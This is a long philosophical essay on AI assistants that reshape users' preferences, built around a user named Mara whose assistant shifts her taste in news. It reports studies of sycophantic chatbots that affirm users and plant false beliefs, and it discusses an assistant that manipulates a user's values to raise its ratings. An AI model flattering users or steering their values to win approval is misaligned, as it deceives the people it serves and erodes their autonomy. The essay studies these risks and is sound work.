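In the live experiment, the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the results don't show how people would compare a flattering chatbot with a balanced one. Also, nobody had established that the participants were in the wrong in their own disputes, so the supportive chatbot may have been right about some of them. The imagined disputes are better evidence on this point, because a crowd of outsiders had already judged them.

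In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million real conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They wanted to identify conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgments with the chatbot's, or lead them to hand over personal decisions and actions. The researchers call this disempowerment potential, and they stress that it is not the same as actual harm. A doctor has the same kind of power over a patient and may use it well. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

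Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The researchers then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened.

| Sign of actual harm | Share of thumbs up |
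|---|---|
| The user adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user made a value judgment that was not really their own | Well below average |
| The user acted against their own values | Well below average |

Some of the people who had acted against their values had sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot wrote, and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most of those who adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory about their own family, went on believing it. People seem to approve of such harm unless they recognise it.

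That pattern is partly a product of the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret, among other signs, to identify harmful actions and judgments. People who regret a conversation will rate it badly. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative, because the way the researchers identified those cases did not guarantee approval. But each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

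Training on such ratings can pass the problem on to the model, as Williams and Carroll's 2024 experiment with simulated users showed in an extreme form. Sharma and colleagues tested a more realistic reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgment, sampled 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select one. Selecting from more answers barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. The reward model did not favour these replies as strongly as users' raw ratings did, but it did little to reduce them.

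### What quick ratings leave out

All these ratings measure something narrower than the later judgment. A person who clicks a thumbs up has usually not yet experienced the result. She may not know whether the advice was accurate, how her sister reacted to the message, or what an adviser who disagreed with her would have said. Her rating is good evidence that she liked the reply when she read it, and it may also show that the reply was clear or solved a small problem in a way she could check at once.

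Ratings can fall when people find out what happened, as they did for the assistant trained on immediate feedback in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment. The users who regretted sending the chatbot's messages also changed their minds. These cases give us reason to distrust immediate approval, but they favour later judgment, because people recognised the error later.

A defender of modelled judges therefore can't use the studies of sycophancy to dismiss what Mara thinks after a year. Cheng and colleagues questioned people straight after a single exchange, and Sharma and colleagues examined conversations one at a time, so neither group could tell whether approval would last for months or whether lasting approval would survive better information. The high ratings for false beliefs do suggest that time alone may not be enough to make approval trustworthy. Someone whose chatbot has convinced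 him that his colleagues are spying on him may approve of the chatbot more each month, since he will interpret new events as further proof.

### Changes that people do not notice

Mara has no false belief of this kind, but she may not have noticed how far her politics have moved. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that repeated use of AI systems can cause inauthentic value shifts, which are changes in what people care about that they do not detect and might reject if they did. They propose that a change of values is authentic only if the person is able to become aware of it. Otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits the commitments that matter most to her.

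Their evidence includes a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, in which people used a writing assistant biased towards one side to write about whether social media is good for society. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards tended to follow the bias. Only 10% of participants noticed the bias when it matched their own view, and 30% when it did not. The experiment shows that a biased assistant can shift people's opinions on one topic without their realising, but this is a smaller change than a shift in their values.

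Aboodi made two objections in a commentary published later in 2025. *Inauthentic Value Shifts* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2026), a reply to the commentary, summarises them. The first is that such shifts may be a problem when manipulation causes them, but are not a separate problem. The second is that only certain cultures, mainly rich Western ones, worry about authenticity and autonomy in this way. Buijsman and colleagues maintain that alienation from one's own identity is a problem in itself, and that it particularly affects people outside those cultures because chatbots tend to reflect American values.

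The extent of the disagreement over the first objection depends on what counts as manipulation. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, points out that standard accounts require a manipulative intention or attitude, and that nobody can identify one in many cases where an algorithm selects what people see. On those accounts, Aboodi's position would leave out much of AI systems' influence. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* presents a broader account, the indifference view, on which influence is manipulative if the influencer did not choose the method in order to show people reasons. An assistant that selects articles only because they raise its ratings would seem to meet that definition, whether or not it has intentions.

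The two positions differ most clearly when there is no manipulation even on the broad account. Suppose the assistant has no aims for Mara's politics and recommends certain partisan papers because their critics give the best reasons for liking or disliking a performance. She reads the rest of the paper too, and her politics drift without her noticing. On Aboodi's view, nothing is wrong with the change itself, while Buijsman and colleagues would still worry that she cannot assess it. Ordinary life offers some support for Aboodi's view, since people's values also shift unnoticed when they move to a new city or change jobs, and few would say that anyone had wronged them.

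Developers can decide how much weight to give Mara's approval without settling this dispute. If she hasn't noticed the change, she hasn't approved of it. When she gives partisan news a 9, she is judging the news, and nobody has asked her what she thinks of having come to rate it that highly. Developers could show her the old and new ratings side by side and ask. Her answer would carry more weight than either set of ratings alone, though how much more depends on the conditions in which she gives it.

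### Discounting approval without restoring the earlier self

Suppose the developers find that Mara now rates neutral papers 3 partly because the assistant stopped showing them to her. They then have a specific reason to discount her new ratings of news. They have found no such reason to discount her ratings of music, so they should keep those. They can still use her later judgment that opera beats pop by 3 points, whichever news goes with it, but not to rank one kind of news above the other.

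The developers might fill the gap with her earlier ratings of news. Opera with neutral news would then score 8 + 7 = 15, ahead of pop with neutral news at 12 and opera with partisan news at 9. Neither the earlier nor the later Mara ranked that evening first. It may well be the best choice for her, but the developers need another argument to show that, because a flaw in her new ratings does not make the old ones correct.

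Harman doesn't favour the earlier self either. She would still tell a fourteen-year-old who already wants a baby to wait, because waiting would be better for the girl. Neither the girl's earlier wish nor her later gladness changes that. Likewise, the parents of the deaf baby at first prefer to avoid surgery, but Harman thinks they should choose the implant anyway.

The assistant could not have influenced Mara's earlier ratings, which is an advantage, but they may be flawed in other ways. Another recommender might have shaped her taste in news before this one arrived, as in the case where Bob was already a believer on the first day. She also gave opera a 2 before her first lesson.

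## The reply from reflective endorsement

Since Mara's earlier and later ratings may both be flawed, a defender of modelled judges might set both aside and argue that a good judge gives the verdict she would endorse on reflection, with accurate information, enough time to think and nobody trying to sway her. The verdict may differ from what she says tonight, but the defender denies that the judge overrides her, because it applies her own standard.

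People already reason this way about each other. If a guest has drunk too much, his host may hide his car keys, confident that he will agree in the morning. The guest's sober verdict arrives within hours, though, and the host finds out if she was wrong. Mara may never do the reflecting, so developers would have to specify it and predict the result. They would need to settle four things:

- Where the reflection starts. Mara in January and Mara in December might reason their way to different conclusions.
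- What the reflection consists of. She could read, argue with friends or try each kind of life for a while, or a language model could simulate any of these.
- When it stops. A week's thought might settle what she thinks of a newspaper, while a thousand years of it might turn her into someone she would not recognise.
- Why the result binds the actual Mara, who has not done the reflecting.

### Wanting to want something

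The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people, unlike other animals, have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants his drug but also wants to be free of the craving, so the craving moves him against another of his own desires. A willing addict is happy to let the craving move him. Frankfurt thought that a person has free will when he can make the desires that move him match the ones he wants to be moved by. Other philosophers turned this into an account of autonomy in which a desire is a person's own if he identifies with it.

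Mara might give partisan news a 9 and still wish it held her attention less. A judge that took this wish into account would be favouring one of her own attitudes over another, which is milder than replacing her attitudes with someone else's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) covers the main objections. "Identifying" with a desire can mean just admitting that one has it, but an addict can do that with a craving he hates. It can also mean approving of the desire, but that is too strict, since people have many traits that are plainly their own but that they don't approve of. And if the assistant gave Mara her taste for partisan news, it may also have given her the opinion that serious people take sides. That opinion would need testing by a third-order attitude, which would need testing in turn, creating a regress.

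Gerald Dworkin tried to stop the regress with a condition he called procedural independence. According to Vice's *Personal Autonomy* (1999), Dworkin required that a person identify with her desires after critical reflection, and that no influence make this process "in some way alien to the individual". This would presumably rule out hypnosis but allow good teaching. But it leaves open which influences make reflection alien, which was the original difficulty. Vice argues that a person can meet both conditions and still lack autonomy. Dworkin later dropped the explicit requirement of identification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he instead required the capacity to ask whether one identifies with one's desires.

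John Christman looked to the history of a desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman set in 1991 for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire:

1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended.
2. Her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
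3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

This account is the easiest of the three for developers to use, because they have records of what the assistant did. They could show Mara which articles it sent her, in what order, and when it stopped sending neutral papers. If she would have resisted the change had she seen this, her new taste in news fails the test. She almost certainly would not have resisted the opera lessons, since she asked for them. The test therefore distinguishes the two changes without anyone having to decide whether opera is better than pop.

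It has weaknesses that Christman (1993) admits in *Defending Historical Autonomy*. What somebody would have done can depend on accidents, so Mara might resist merely because she saw the records on a day when the company had overcharged her. People can also object to how they acquired a trait without objecting to the trait. Christman's example is a pianist who loves being able to play but hates his teacher's methods. Christman's later work replaces resistance with alienation, a standard that Quante (2012) assesses in *Autonomous by default*. The question is then whether Mara would feel estranged from her love of opera if she knew how she acquired it. The pianist would not feel estranged from his ability to play, so this version handles his case better.

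### Advice from a better-informed self

Developers can use hierarchical and historical accounts to decide which of Mara's attitudes to discount, but not what to put in their place. Ideal-adviser theories offer a way to choose the replacements. According to Peter Railton, a person's good is what he would want his actual self to want if he were fully informed and thinking clearly. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels miserable and craves milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If he knew this, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

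Michael Smith gave a similar account of what people have reason to do, and stressed that the ideal self is an adviser, not an example to copy. Suppose a squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat. A perfectly rational version of him would cross the court and shake hands. The actual player is so angry that he would hit his opponent if he got close, so his rational self would advise him to leave.

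Unlike Mara's earlier self, an informed Mara acting as her adviser would know what it is like to love opera, and might want lessons for the Mara who doesn't yet care about it.

David Sobel and Connie Rosati published objections to these theories in the mid-1990s. The adviser needs to know what each life open to her would be like to live before she can compare them. In Sobel's example, an adviser who has experienced many possible first kisses can no longer experience one as someone who has never kissed anybody. Mara's adviser would have the same trouble with opera, because she can't hear it both as a newcomer and as someone who has loved it for twenty years. Erasing her memory between lives would keep each experience fresh, but she would still have to compare the lives at the end from one point of view, with one set of sensitivities.

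Rosati added that what people can appreciate depends on their character, so there may be no neutral character for the adviser to have. Someone who had appreciated every possible life would also be so unlike Mara that Mara could reasonably ask why that person's preferences should settle anything for her.

David Enoch's 2005 article "Why Idealize?" asks what justifies idealizing people's desires. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out the challenge and answers it. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to put a fresh battery in his watch, because the time is independent of what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, every reading would be correct and the battery would not matter. Enoch thinks desires raise the same problem. If Mara's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why the developers should improve them first. If reflection only helps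 her detect what is good for her independently of her desires, then her endorsement is only a sign of what is good for her, and the developers should say what that is.

Sobel replies that information makes a desire more truly a desire for its object. A careful test of someone's favourite ice cream would have her clear her palate between flavours, so that she responds to the flavours themselves and not to other tastes in her mouth, such as toothpaste. The test doesn't assume that some flavour is the right answer. Similarly, someone who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, and doesn't know how unhappy they would be together, wants a different marriage from the one she would have.

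This is a good answer to Enoch, but it helps the defender of modelled judges with only half of Mara's case. She rated opera 2 before she knew what listening to it with some understanding was like, so her rating was barely about opera. She already knows what reading partisan papers is like, though, so Sobel's argument gives the developers no reason to correct her 9 unless she is mistaken about something, such as how much the papers leave out.

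The reply also doesn't settle who may decide. Railton wanted an account of a person's good that would not be "intolerably alienating", and Sobel argues that informed desires meet this standard. Visitors who ask local people where to eat don't feel alienated when they hear about a restaurant they would like, but they still choose where to eat. Railton's theory explains why clear fluids are better for Lonnie than milk, but it doesn't give anyone the right to take his milk away.

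Sobel mentions a common complaint that nobody could know much about what a highly idealised person would want. This doesn't refute a theory of well-being, because something may be good for Mara even if nobody can find out. But it is a practical problem for a scoring rule, which has to produce a number.

### Extrapolating what people would want

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, made the best-known proposal for giving such a standard to a machine. He suggested that a very powerful AI system should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. The system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act where those predicted wishes agree, and it would need less agreement to rule out an action than to take one.

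In a simple case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box B respects what he wants better than following his words. Yudkowsky recognised that most cases are harder, and proposed tracking how uncertain a prediction is, how far a person's predicted wishes contradict one another, and how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. He called this last measure distance. The distance is tiny if Mara would want a different newspaper on learning that hers had invented a story, but enormous if it would take a thousand years of thought for her to give up music for something she cannot now understand.

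The proposal leaves the choice of process to the people concerned, whose wishes are to be extrapolated as they would wish. This is in the spirit of the reply, but it is circular. Mara may now want her future views to come from reading and argument, but she might prefer meditation if she had thought for longer. The system already needs a process to decide which of these wishes counts. Similarly, the system should shut down in an orderly way if people's extrapolated wishes are against running it, but it can identify those wishes only through its own extrapolation.

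Yudkowsky was also writing about a decision with enormous consequences for humanity as a whole, where it makes sense to wait for broad agreement. But an assistant choosing how Mara spends her evening has to act by eight o'clock.

### A chain of delegates

A later proposal avoids the leap from the present person to a distant, idealised one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is mainly about getting an AI system to report honestly what it knows. In its central example, a system guarding a diamond can predict what the security camera will show, and might choose a plan that looks fine on camera because a thief has tampered with the picture. People could reject the plan if they could get truthful answers to simple questions, such as whether the diamond is still there.

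An appendix discusses how people could use such answers to set a powerful system's goals. People can judge what the next day should be like, but they can't just ask the system how good the distant future will be, because the answer may depend on ideas they don't yet have. Here is how the procedure applies to Mara.

1. The system considers many actions and predicts the world that would follow from each. Most of these worlds contain a Mara of tomorrow.
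2. Today's Mara asks what happens to each of these people over the next 24 hours. One of them gets dinner and another misses it. She picks the one she would most like to hand her decisions to, who need not be a version of herself.
3. The person she picked chooses a delegate in turn, from the same range of possible worlds. That person lives in the future, so the system has to predict the choice.
4. The choices continue for a long time, and the delegates gradually become wise enough to have opinions about the distant future.
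5. The system takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

If $U_{H_t}(h)$ is how much delegate $H_t$ would like to hand over to person $h$, then in a world without chance

$$H_{t+1}=\arg\max_h U_{H_t}(h).$$

When chance is involved, each delegate chooses a probability distribution over people, and the system has to combine the preferences of everyone who might be choosing. Christiano and colleagues offer the scheme as an illustration and don't claim that it is precise or even necessarily desirable.

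The chain allows values to grow. The hundredth Mara need not share the tastes of the first, and may love opera or music nobody has composed yet. But each change must look acceptable to somebody who has not yet undergone it, a check that final scoring lacks.

As a second protection, Christiano and colleagues separate the person who evaluates a world from the people who live in it. A delegate in one possible future judges a different future, using the system's answers about what happens there. Making a world's inhabitants easy to please therefore does not raise its score.

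Neither protection catches manipulation that looks harmless at every step. Mara's rating of partisan news rose by 8 points in a year, or about 0.15 points a week. In any given week, she would have had little reason to reject the person she would be a week later. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a brilliant marketer designs a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote his life to making paperclips. The viewer cannot point to any moment when his thinking went wrong.

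The suggested remedy is to compare the advertisement with the others he might have seen. They all looked equally good to him beforehand, and after seeing almost any of them he would later think the paperclips are a bad idea, so the one exception gets little weight. Suppose Mara could have read any one of twenty reviews one evening, and all looked equally appealing. Nineteen of them would leave her still rating partisan news 1 a year later, and one would leave her rating it 9. The average is 1.4, so the judge stays close to her old view, and nobody has to identify the manipulation.

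But lucky discoveries have the same pattern. If only one of twenty recordings would have made Mara love opera, raising her rating from 2 to 8, the average is 2.3, and the judge dismisses a change she might treasure. Christiano and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. If people slowly went mad in almost every atmosphere except the usual one, an average over possible atmospheres would favour madness. They suggest treating the average as a presumption, which people can overturn by showing that some condition is closest to the one human beings are used to. That works for air but not for opera lessons, which are no closer than the alternatives to what human beings are used to.

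Small mistakes could also accumulate. If each daily choice had a one in a thousand chance of sending the chain permanently off course, the chance that it had gone wrong would be about 31% after a year and 97% after ten. Christiano and colleagues accept the risk as nearly unavoidable, because people's ordinary choices also shape who they will be tomorrow. The comparison is partly fair, but people who live through their mistakes can notice and correct some of them, whereas a prediction of the whole chain includes only the corrections that the system predicts.

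Discussion of the proposal has brought out further difficulties:

- As the predicted worlds get stranger, delegates may be unable to judge them and may fall back on asking whether the people there seem happy. That would restore the incentive to manipulate those people.
- A delegate who realises that an earlier choice was a mistake may keep quiet, since correcting it would mean that the delegate never exists.
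- The chain may lead to people in very unlikely worlds, whom the system has no practice in predicting. Restricting it to people much like those who will really exist would help, at the cost of ruling out some of the wiser delegates.
- People's views normally develop through contact with others, many of whom are competing to influence them. It is hard to say in advance which of those influences the delegates should welcome.

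Mara makes only the first choice, and this matters most for the charge about autonomy. From the second link onwards, the system predicts what people would choose, so the chain is a modelled judge. Christiano and colleagues reduce the role of these predictions by pointing out that the system needs to know very little about what later people will want. It can keep them safe, gather resources they could use for many purposes, and wait for them to work out their views. In Mara's case, the assistant would leave her able to choose either kind of newspaper next year and ask her then. The more the assistant works this way, the less it relies on a prediction of her reflective verdict.

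### When the influence shapes the reflection

Suppose Mara spends a week in December thinking about what she reads. She examines her reasons calmly, finds no false beliefs, and concludes that partisan papers are better because neutral ones avoid taking responsibility. But she learned to think of neutrality as cowardice from the papers the assistant chose. Although her endorsement is sincere and reflective, it comes from the influence she is supposed to be assessing.

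Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Frankfurt as holding that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Mele's counterexample is a woman who worked hard to become exceptionally kind. Manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer overnight, and she acts on them the next morning. Frankfurt's view implies that she is fully responsible, which many people find hard to believe. Frankfurt and Mele are discussing moral responsibility, but the example is at least as much of a problem for the claim that wholehearted endorsement guarantees autonomy.

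It does not settle Mara's case. The condition Mele draws from such examples covers people whose values manipulators have changed suddenly and radically, without consent. Mara's values changed over a year, one article at a time, and she thought about what she read. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes a family of views on which manipulation undermines responsibility when it bypasses a person's capacities to control her mental life, such as the capacity to assess, endorse and sustain her values. The assistant bypassed Mara's capacities only in part, because she assessed every article but never assessed how the articles were selected.

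An alignment proposal that looks only at the end result has the same weakness as Frankfurt's account. Kanwal and Tran define reflective endorsement as

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau)=D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T),$$

where $\tau$ is the whole course of events and $\theta_T$ is the person's preferences at the chosen end date $T$. An agent that can shape $\theta_T$ can shape the endorsement. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could instead require endorsement over a period of time. This would catch a passing enthusiasm but not a lasting conversion. Their other conditions, such as the limit on how far preferences may move, have to do the protecting.

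Looking for signs of discomfort does not solve the problem either. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to classify conversations, and gave it criteria for telling distorted values from legitimate development. Signs of distortion included users saying they had felt talked into a moral position, or accepting the chatbot's moral framing wholesale and rejecting it later. The user also had to connect the regret to something the chatbot had said or done. These are sensible rules for avoiding false alarms, but they can identify an influence only once it has partly worn off, so Mara in December would show none of the signs.

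The obvious remedy is to start the reflection from Mara as she was before the assistant influenced her, and to give her the facts that the later Mara has learned. She can then consider the argument that neutrality is cowardly without having absorbed it from a year of headlines. The delegation chain does this. The drawback is that some reasons may be visible only to people who have changed, just as no summary would have shown Mara in January what she now hears in an opera.

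Developers can also help the actual Mara reflect, instead of predicting what she would conclude. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment (2025)* describes a system in which a language model guides users through a reflective dialogue to help them say how an AI agent should behave. The design rests on research suggesting that people rarely have ready-made preferences in new situations and form them as they reflect. But if reflection partly creates a preference, whoever guides the dialogue has some power over the result, so Mara's assistant should not guide it.

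### Two selves who reflect well and disagree

Even without manipulation, reflection would sometimes give no single answer. Suppose that in January Mara thinks hard about news and concludes that she wants neutral newspapers, because she values being able to talk to people across the political divide. In December she thinks just as hard and concludes that some disputes have a right side and that a newspaper should say so. Both times she has her facts right, and she understands the reasons for the other view but finds them weaker.

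Smith would expect the disagreement to end eventually, since he held that fully rational people would converge in their desires. If he is right, at least one of the two Maras hasn't thought enough. The reply would then still work in principle, but it would be harder to use because developers can't tell how much thinking is enough. If what is good for a person depends on desires that reason doesn't dictate, as Sobel believes, there may be no single set of desires for the two Maras to converge on.

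Mara might reach different conclusions depending on which book she read first or whom she argued with. Developers could look for this by simulating her reflection many times and checking whether the conclusions agree. But simulated people tend to be too alike, as Peng and colleagues found with their digital twins, so a hundred simulations of Mara might agree because of the model's biases. Wide disagreement would be more informative, since it would show that the model did not produce a stable verdict.

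If Mara's reflective selves disagree, a judge that picks one is doing more than reporting what she would endorse. The developers could choose the January self because the assistant could not have influenced her, or the December self because Mara has to live with the result, but they would need to defend either choice on grounds other than her endorsement. Requiring every possible self to agree would block too much, for the same reasons as the unanimity rule.

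The judge would do better to give no verdict on the disputed point. It can score the assistant on music if both reflective selves would rank opera above pop, but leave news out of the score and let Mara choose her papers. The assistant would then gain nothing directly from changing her politics, although they might still drift as a side effect of how it teaches her opera. The reply still works in this form, but only for matters on which the reflective selves agree.

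### Endorsing a value, a change or a judge

So far the reply has concerned whether Mara would endorse a verdict about her evenings. The verdict is one of several things she could endorse, and she might endorse some but not others.

| What she considers | The question for her | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| A value | Is opera worth caring about? | Yes, it is one of the best things in her life |
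| A change of values | Was this an acceptable way to come to care about it? | No, if the assistant hid her pop records to speed up the lessons |
| A judge | Should this model's verdicts decide how the assistant scores? | No, even though she agrees with most of them |

The first two answers can conflict, as Christman's pianist illustrates. They can also conflict in the opposite direction. Someone who changes her mind after a fair and open debate may wish she could still believe what she used to, yet have no complaint about how she lost the belief.

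Endorsing a judge is different from agreeing with its decisions. A citizen can accept a court's authority and still think it decided a case wrongly. He can also agree with everything a self-appointed court decides and deny that it had the right to decide. Mara might likewise deny that a model had the right to judge her evenings, even if it always ranked them as she would on reflection.

The defender therefore needs to show that Mara would endorse the judge as well as its verdicts. Knowing how her taste in news changed, she might want a standard that the assistant cannot change, much as people who know they overspend may want a fixed limit on their cards. But that prediction also depends on where her reflection starts and when it stops. In January she would probably welcome a judge that protects her existing tastes, but in December she might find the same judge insulting. Predicted approval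 at both times would be much stronger support than predicted approval at only one, though the developers could find out more directly by asking her.

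## The reply from consent to the scheme

The developers could also ask Mara in January whether she wants a model of her current values to score her assistant. If she knowingly agrees, a defender can say that the model doesn't override her in December, because she authorized it. People exercise autonomy when they appoint a trustee or ask a friend to hold their cigarettes, and they would have less control over their lives if others could disregard these choices.

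Unlike the appeal to reflective endorsement, this reply doesn't rest on a prediction. Mara either agreed or she didn't, and other people can check the terms. But she agreed in January and objects in December, so the defender has to explain why the agreement should prevail over the objection.

### What a valid agreement needs

Ticking a box under the terms of service would not be enough. Mara's agreement would have to meet several conditions:

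- **Information.** She needs to know that the model keeps her January values, and that it may one day score an evening at 3 when she rates it 17. She also needs a fair account of how often such models get people wrong.
- **Real alternatives.** If every assistant comes with the same judge, or her employer insists on it, her agreement shows little more than that she needs an assistant.
- **Scope.** Accepting a judge for music and news does not mean accepting one for her friendships or her medical care.
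- **Duration.** She might hold herself to her present tastes for three months but not for ten years.
- **A way out.** She needs to know how she can end the arrangement, and who decides if the company doubts that she means it.

Information is the hardest part of consent to supply. Before she agrees, Mara can learn how the judge works but not what it is like to love opera. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill argued that people's judgment of their own interests deserves trust when it rests on their own experience. He did not extend that trust to decisions that people make before they have the experience and are not allowed to reverse afterwards, so he wanted the law to be wary of contracts that bind someone forever.

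### Binding oneself against a future illness

The closest existing practice is the self-binding directive in psychiatry. Someone with bipolar disorder may know that during a manic episode she will refuse treatment and may ruin her finances or her marriage. While she is well, she can write a directive that tells clinicians to treat her in a future episode even if she then refuses. These directives are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release when he heard the Sirens. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* points out that people cannot revoke them in the circumstances for which they wrote them.

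The Netherlands is one of very few countries with specific rules for such directives. Under the text of the law published by the Dutch government, anyone aged 16 or over who can reasonably assess their own interests may write one together with their clinician. An independent doctor, or another expert from an approved category, has to certify that ability. The directive must state:

- the circumstances in which clinicians must give compulsory care to prevent serious harm
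- what care they may give, and for how long at most
- when the compulsory care ends
- how long the directive remains valid
- which relatives or friends to contact.

The person may change or withdraw the directive before it expires, but must again meet the requirements for making it, including the certificate. Clinicians can't act on the directive alone, because a judge must authorise the treatment and a second, independent psychiatrist must review it (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025, *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*).

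These safeguards take time. According to Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, authorisation can take more than four weeks, although early treatment is one of the main reasons for writing a directive. A Dutch government draft bill, *Wijziging van de Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg*, would let clinicians begin treatment once the case is before the court, if the circumstances described in the directive have arisen and the usual criteria for compulsory care are met. An interview study with the same main title as Scholten's comparison reports very low completion rates for directives since the first Dutch rules in 2008.

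Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey of 932 people who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder. Of the respondents, 719 (77%) thought it a good idea for others to respect a person's advance plan even if the person no longer agrees with it during an episode, 120 (13%) were undecided and 90 (10%) were against it. The researchers also examined the reasons that 565 respondents gave.

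| Reason or concern | In favour (463) | Undecided (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts my thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| My thinking is still valid when I am ill | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical benefits, such as a lower risk of suicide | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Harm to rights, respect or autonomy | under 1% | 19% | 40% |
| Problems with writing or applying the directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |

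One supporter, who had given staff permission to detain them, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." An opponent described mania as a happy and productive time, and expected psychiatrists to push to treat it anyway. Others worried that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the plan, which would be a small-scale form of value lock-in.

The 77% is not a reliable estimate for patients in general. Only 5.6% of the 20,134 people on a charity's mailing list completed the survey or its version for carers, and the question began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. The respondents' reasons are more informative, because many of them knew what they were agreeing to. About a third of the 565 had been involuntarily detained, including 36% of supporters and 25% of opponents.

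Those reasons do not apply easily to Mara. Supporters accepted being overruled because they expected to lose the ability to decide, and Gergel and colleagues note that most answers seemed to treat this loss as a condition for using the directive. Mara can decide perfectly well in December. The assistant's influence also differs from an episode of illness, though a defender might compare the two. People with bipolar disorder have usually been through episodes and recovered, so they can compare both states of mind, while in January Mara has experienced only one. Episodes also end, and the person who wrote the directive is then there to live with the results, but Mara's new tastes may last for the rest of her life.

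Competent people sometimes bind themselves. Gamblers in Britain can use a national scheme, GAMSTOP, to bar themselves from licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years, and they cannot cancel early. This is closer to Mara's case because nobody has to find the gambler incompetent. But the commitment covers one activity, ends on a known date and only requires companies to withhold a service. Mara could similarly block partisan news for six months without anyone building a model of her.

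### Margo and her directive

Dementia is the harder case, because the earlier person never comes back. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with advanced dementia whom a visiting medical student described as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, while competent, had refused anything beyond palliative treatment if she developed dementia (Bae 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*). In *Advance directives in dementia care*, Shelton and Geppert (2024) ask whether, if Margo catches a pneumonia that antibiotics would easily cure, doctors should withhold them and end a happy life.

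Dworkin thought that respect for Margo required following the directive. He relied on a view of the purpose of autonomy that he had set out in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986). We let people make choices that they know are bad for them, so we don't respect choices only because people usually know what is good for them. If that were our only reason, a directive about a condition the person had never experienced would carry little weight. Dworkin concluded that autonomy protects people's ability to shape a whole life by their own values, and a competent person who decides how her life should end is using that ability.

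He also argued that following the directive would be good for Margo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains his distinction between experiential interests, such as enjoying an afternoon, and critical interests, which are interests in seeing what one values become real. A sailor who loves his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and somebody can preserve it for his sake after he dies. On this view, Margo still has an interest in avoiding a life with dementia, although she no longer understands that interest.

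Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, argued in 1986, before Dworkin's book appeared, that doctors must decide what happens to the patient from now on and can do nothing to help her past self. The sailor's boat suggests an answer, since people can still satisfy a critical interest that belongs to the past. Dresser also argued that severe dementia may change someone's psychology so much that she is no longer the person who made the directive. Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, still favours limits on directives, partly because society has a duty to protect people living with disabilities. In her slides for a talk on the subject, *Advance Care Planning*, she adds that people face barriers to an informed choice and predict poorly what life with dementia will be like.

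Agnieszka Jaworska accepts much of Dworkin's framework, but in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) she rejects his premise that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may have stopped caring about independence but still care deeply about her family. She may be too confused to act on that value on her own, but others can help her do so, and Jaworska thinks this value should outweigh her earlier directive. This argument helps Margo only if she still values something, rather than only enjoying things. Other critics require less. Seana Shiffrin thinks that the ability to make choices and control one's own experience is enough to deserve protection, and *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* defends the view that respect for autonomy requires honouring only the desires a person has now.

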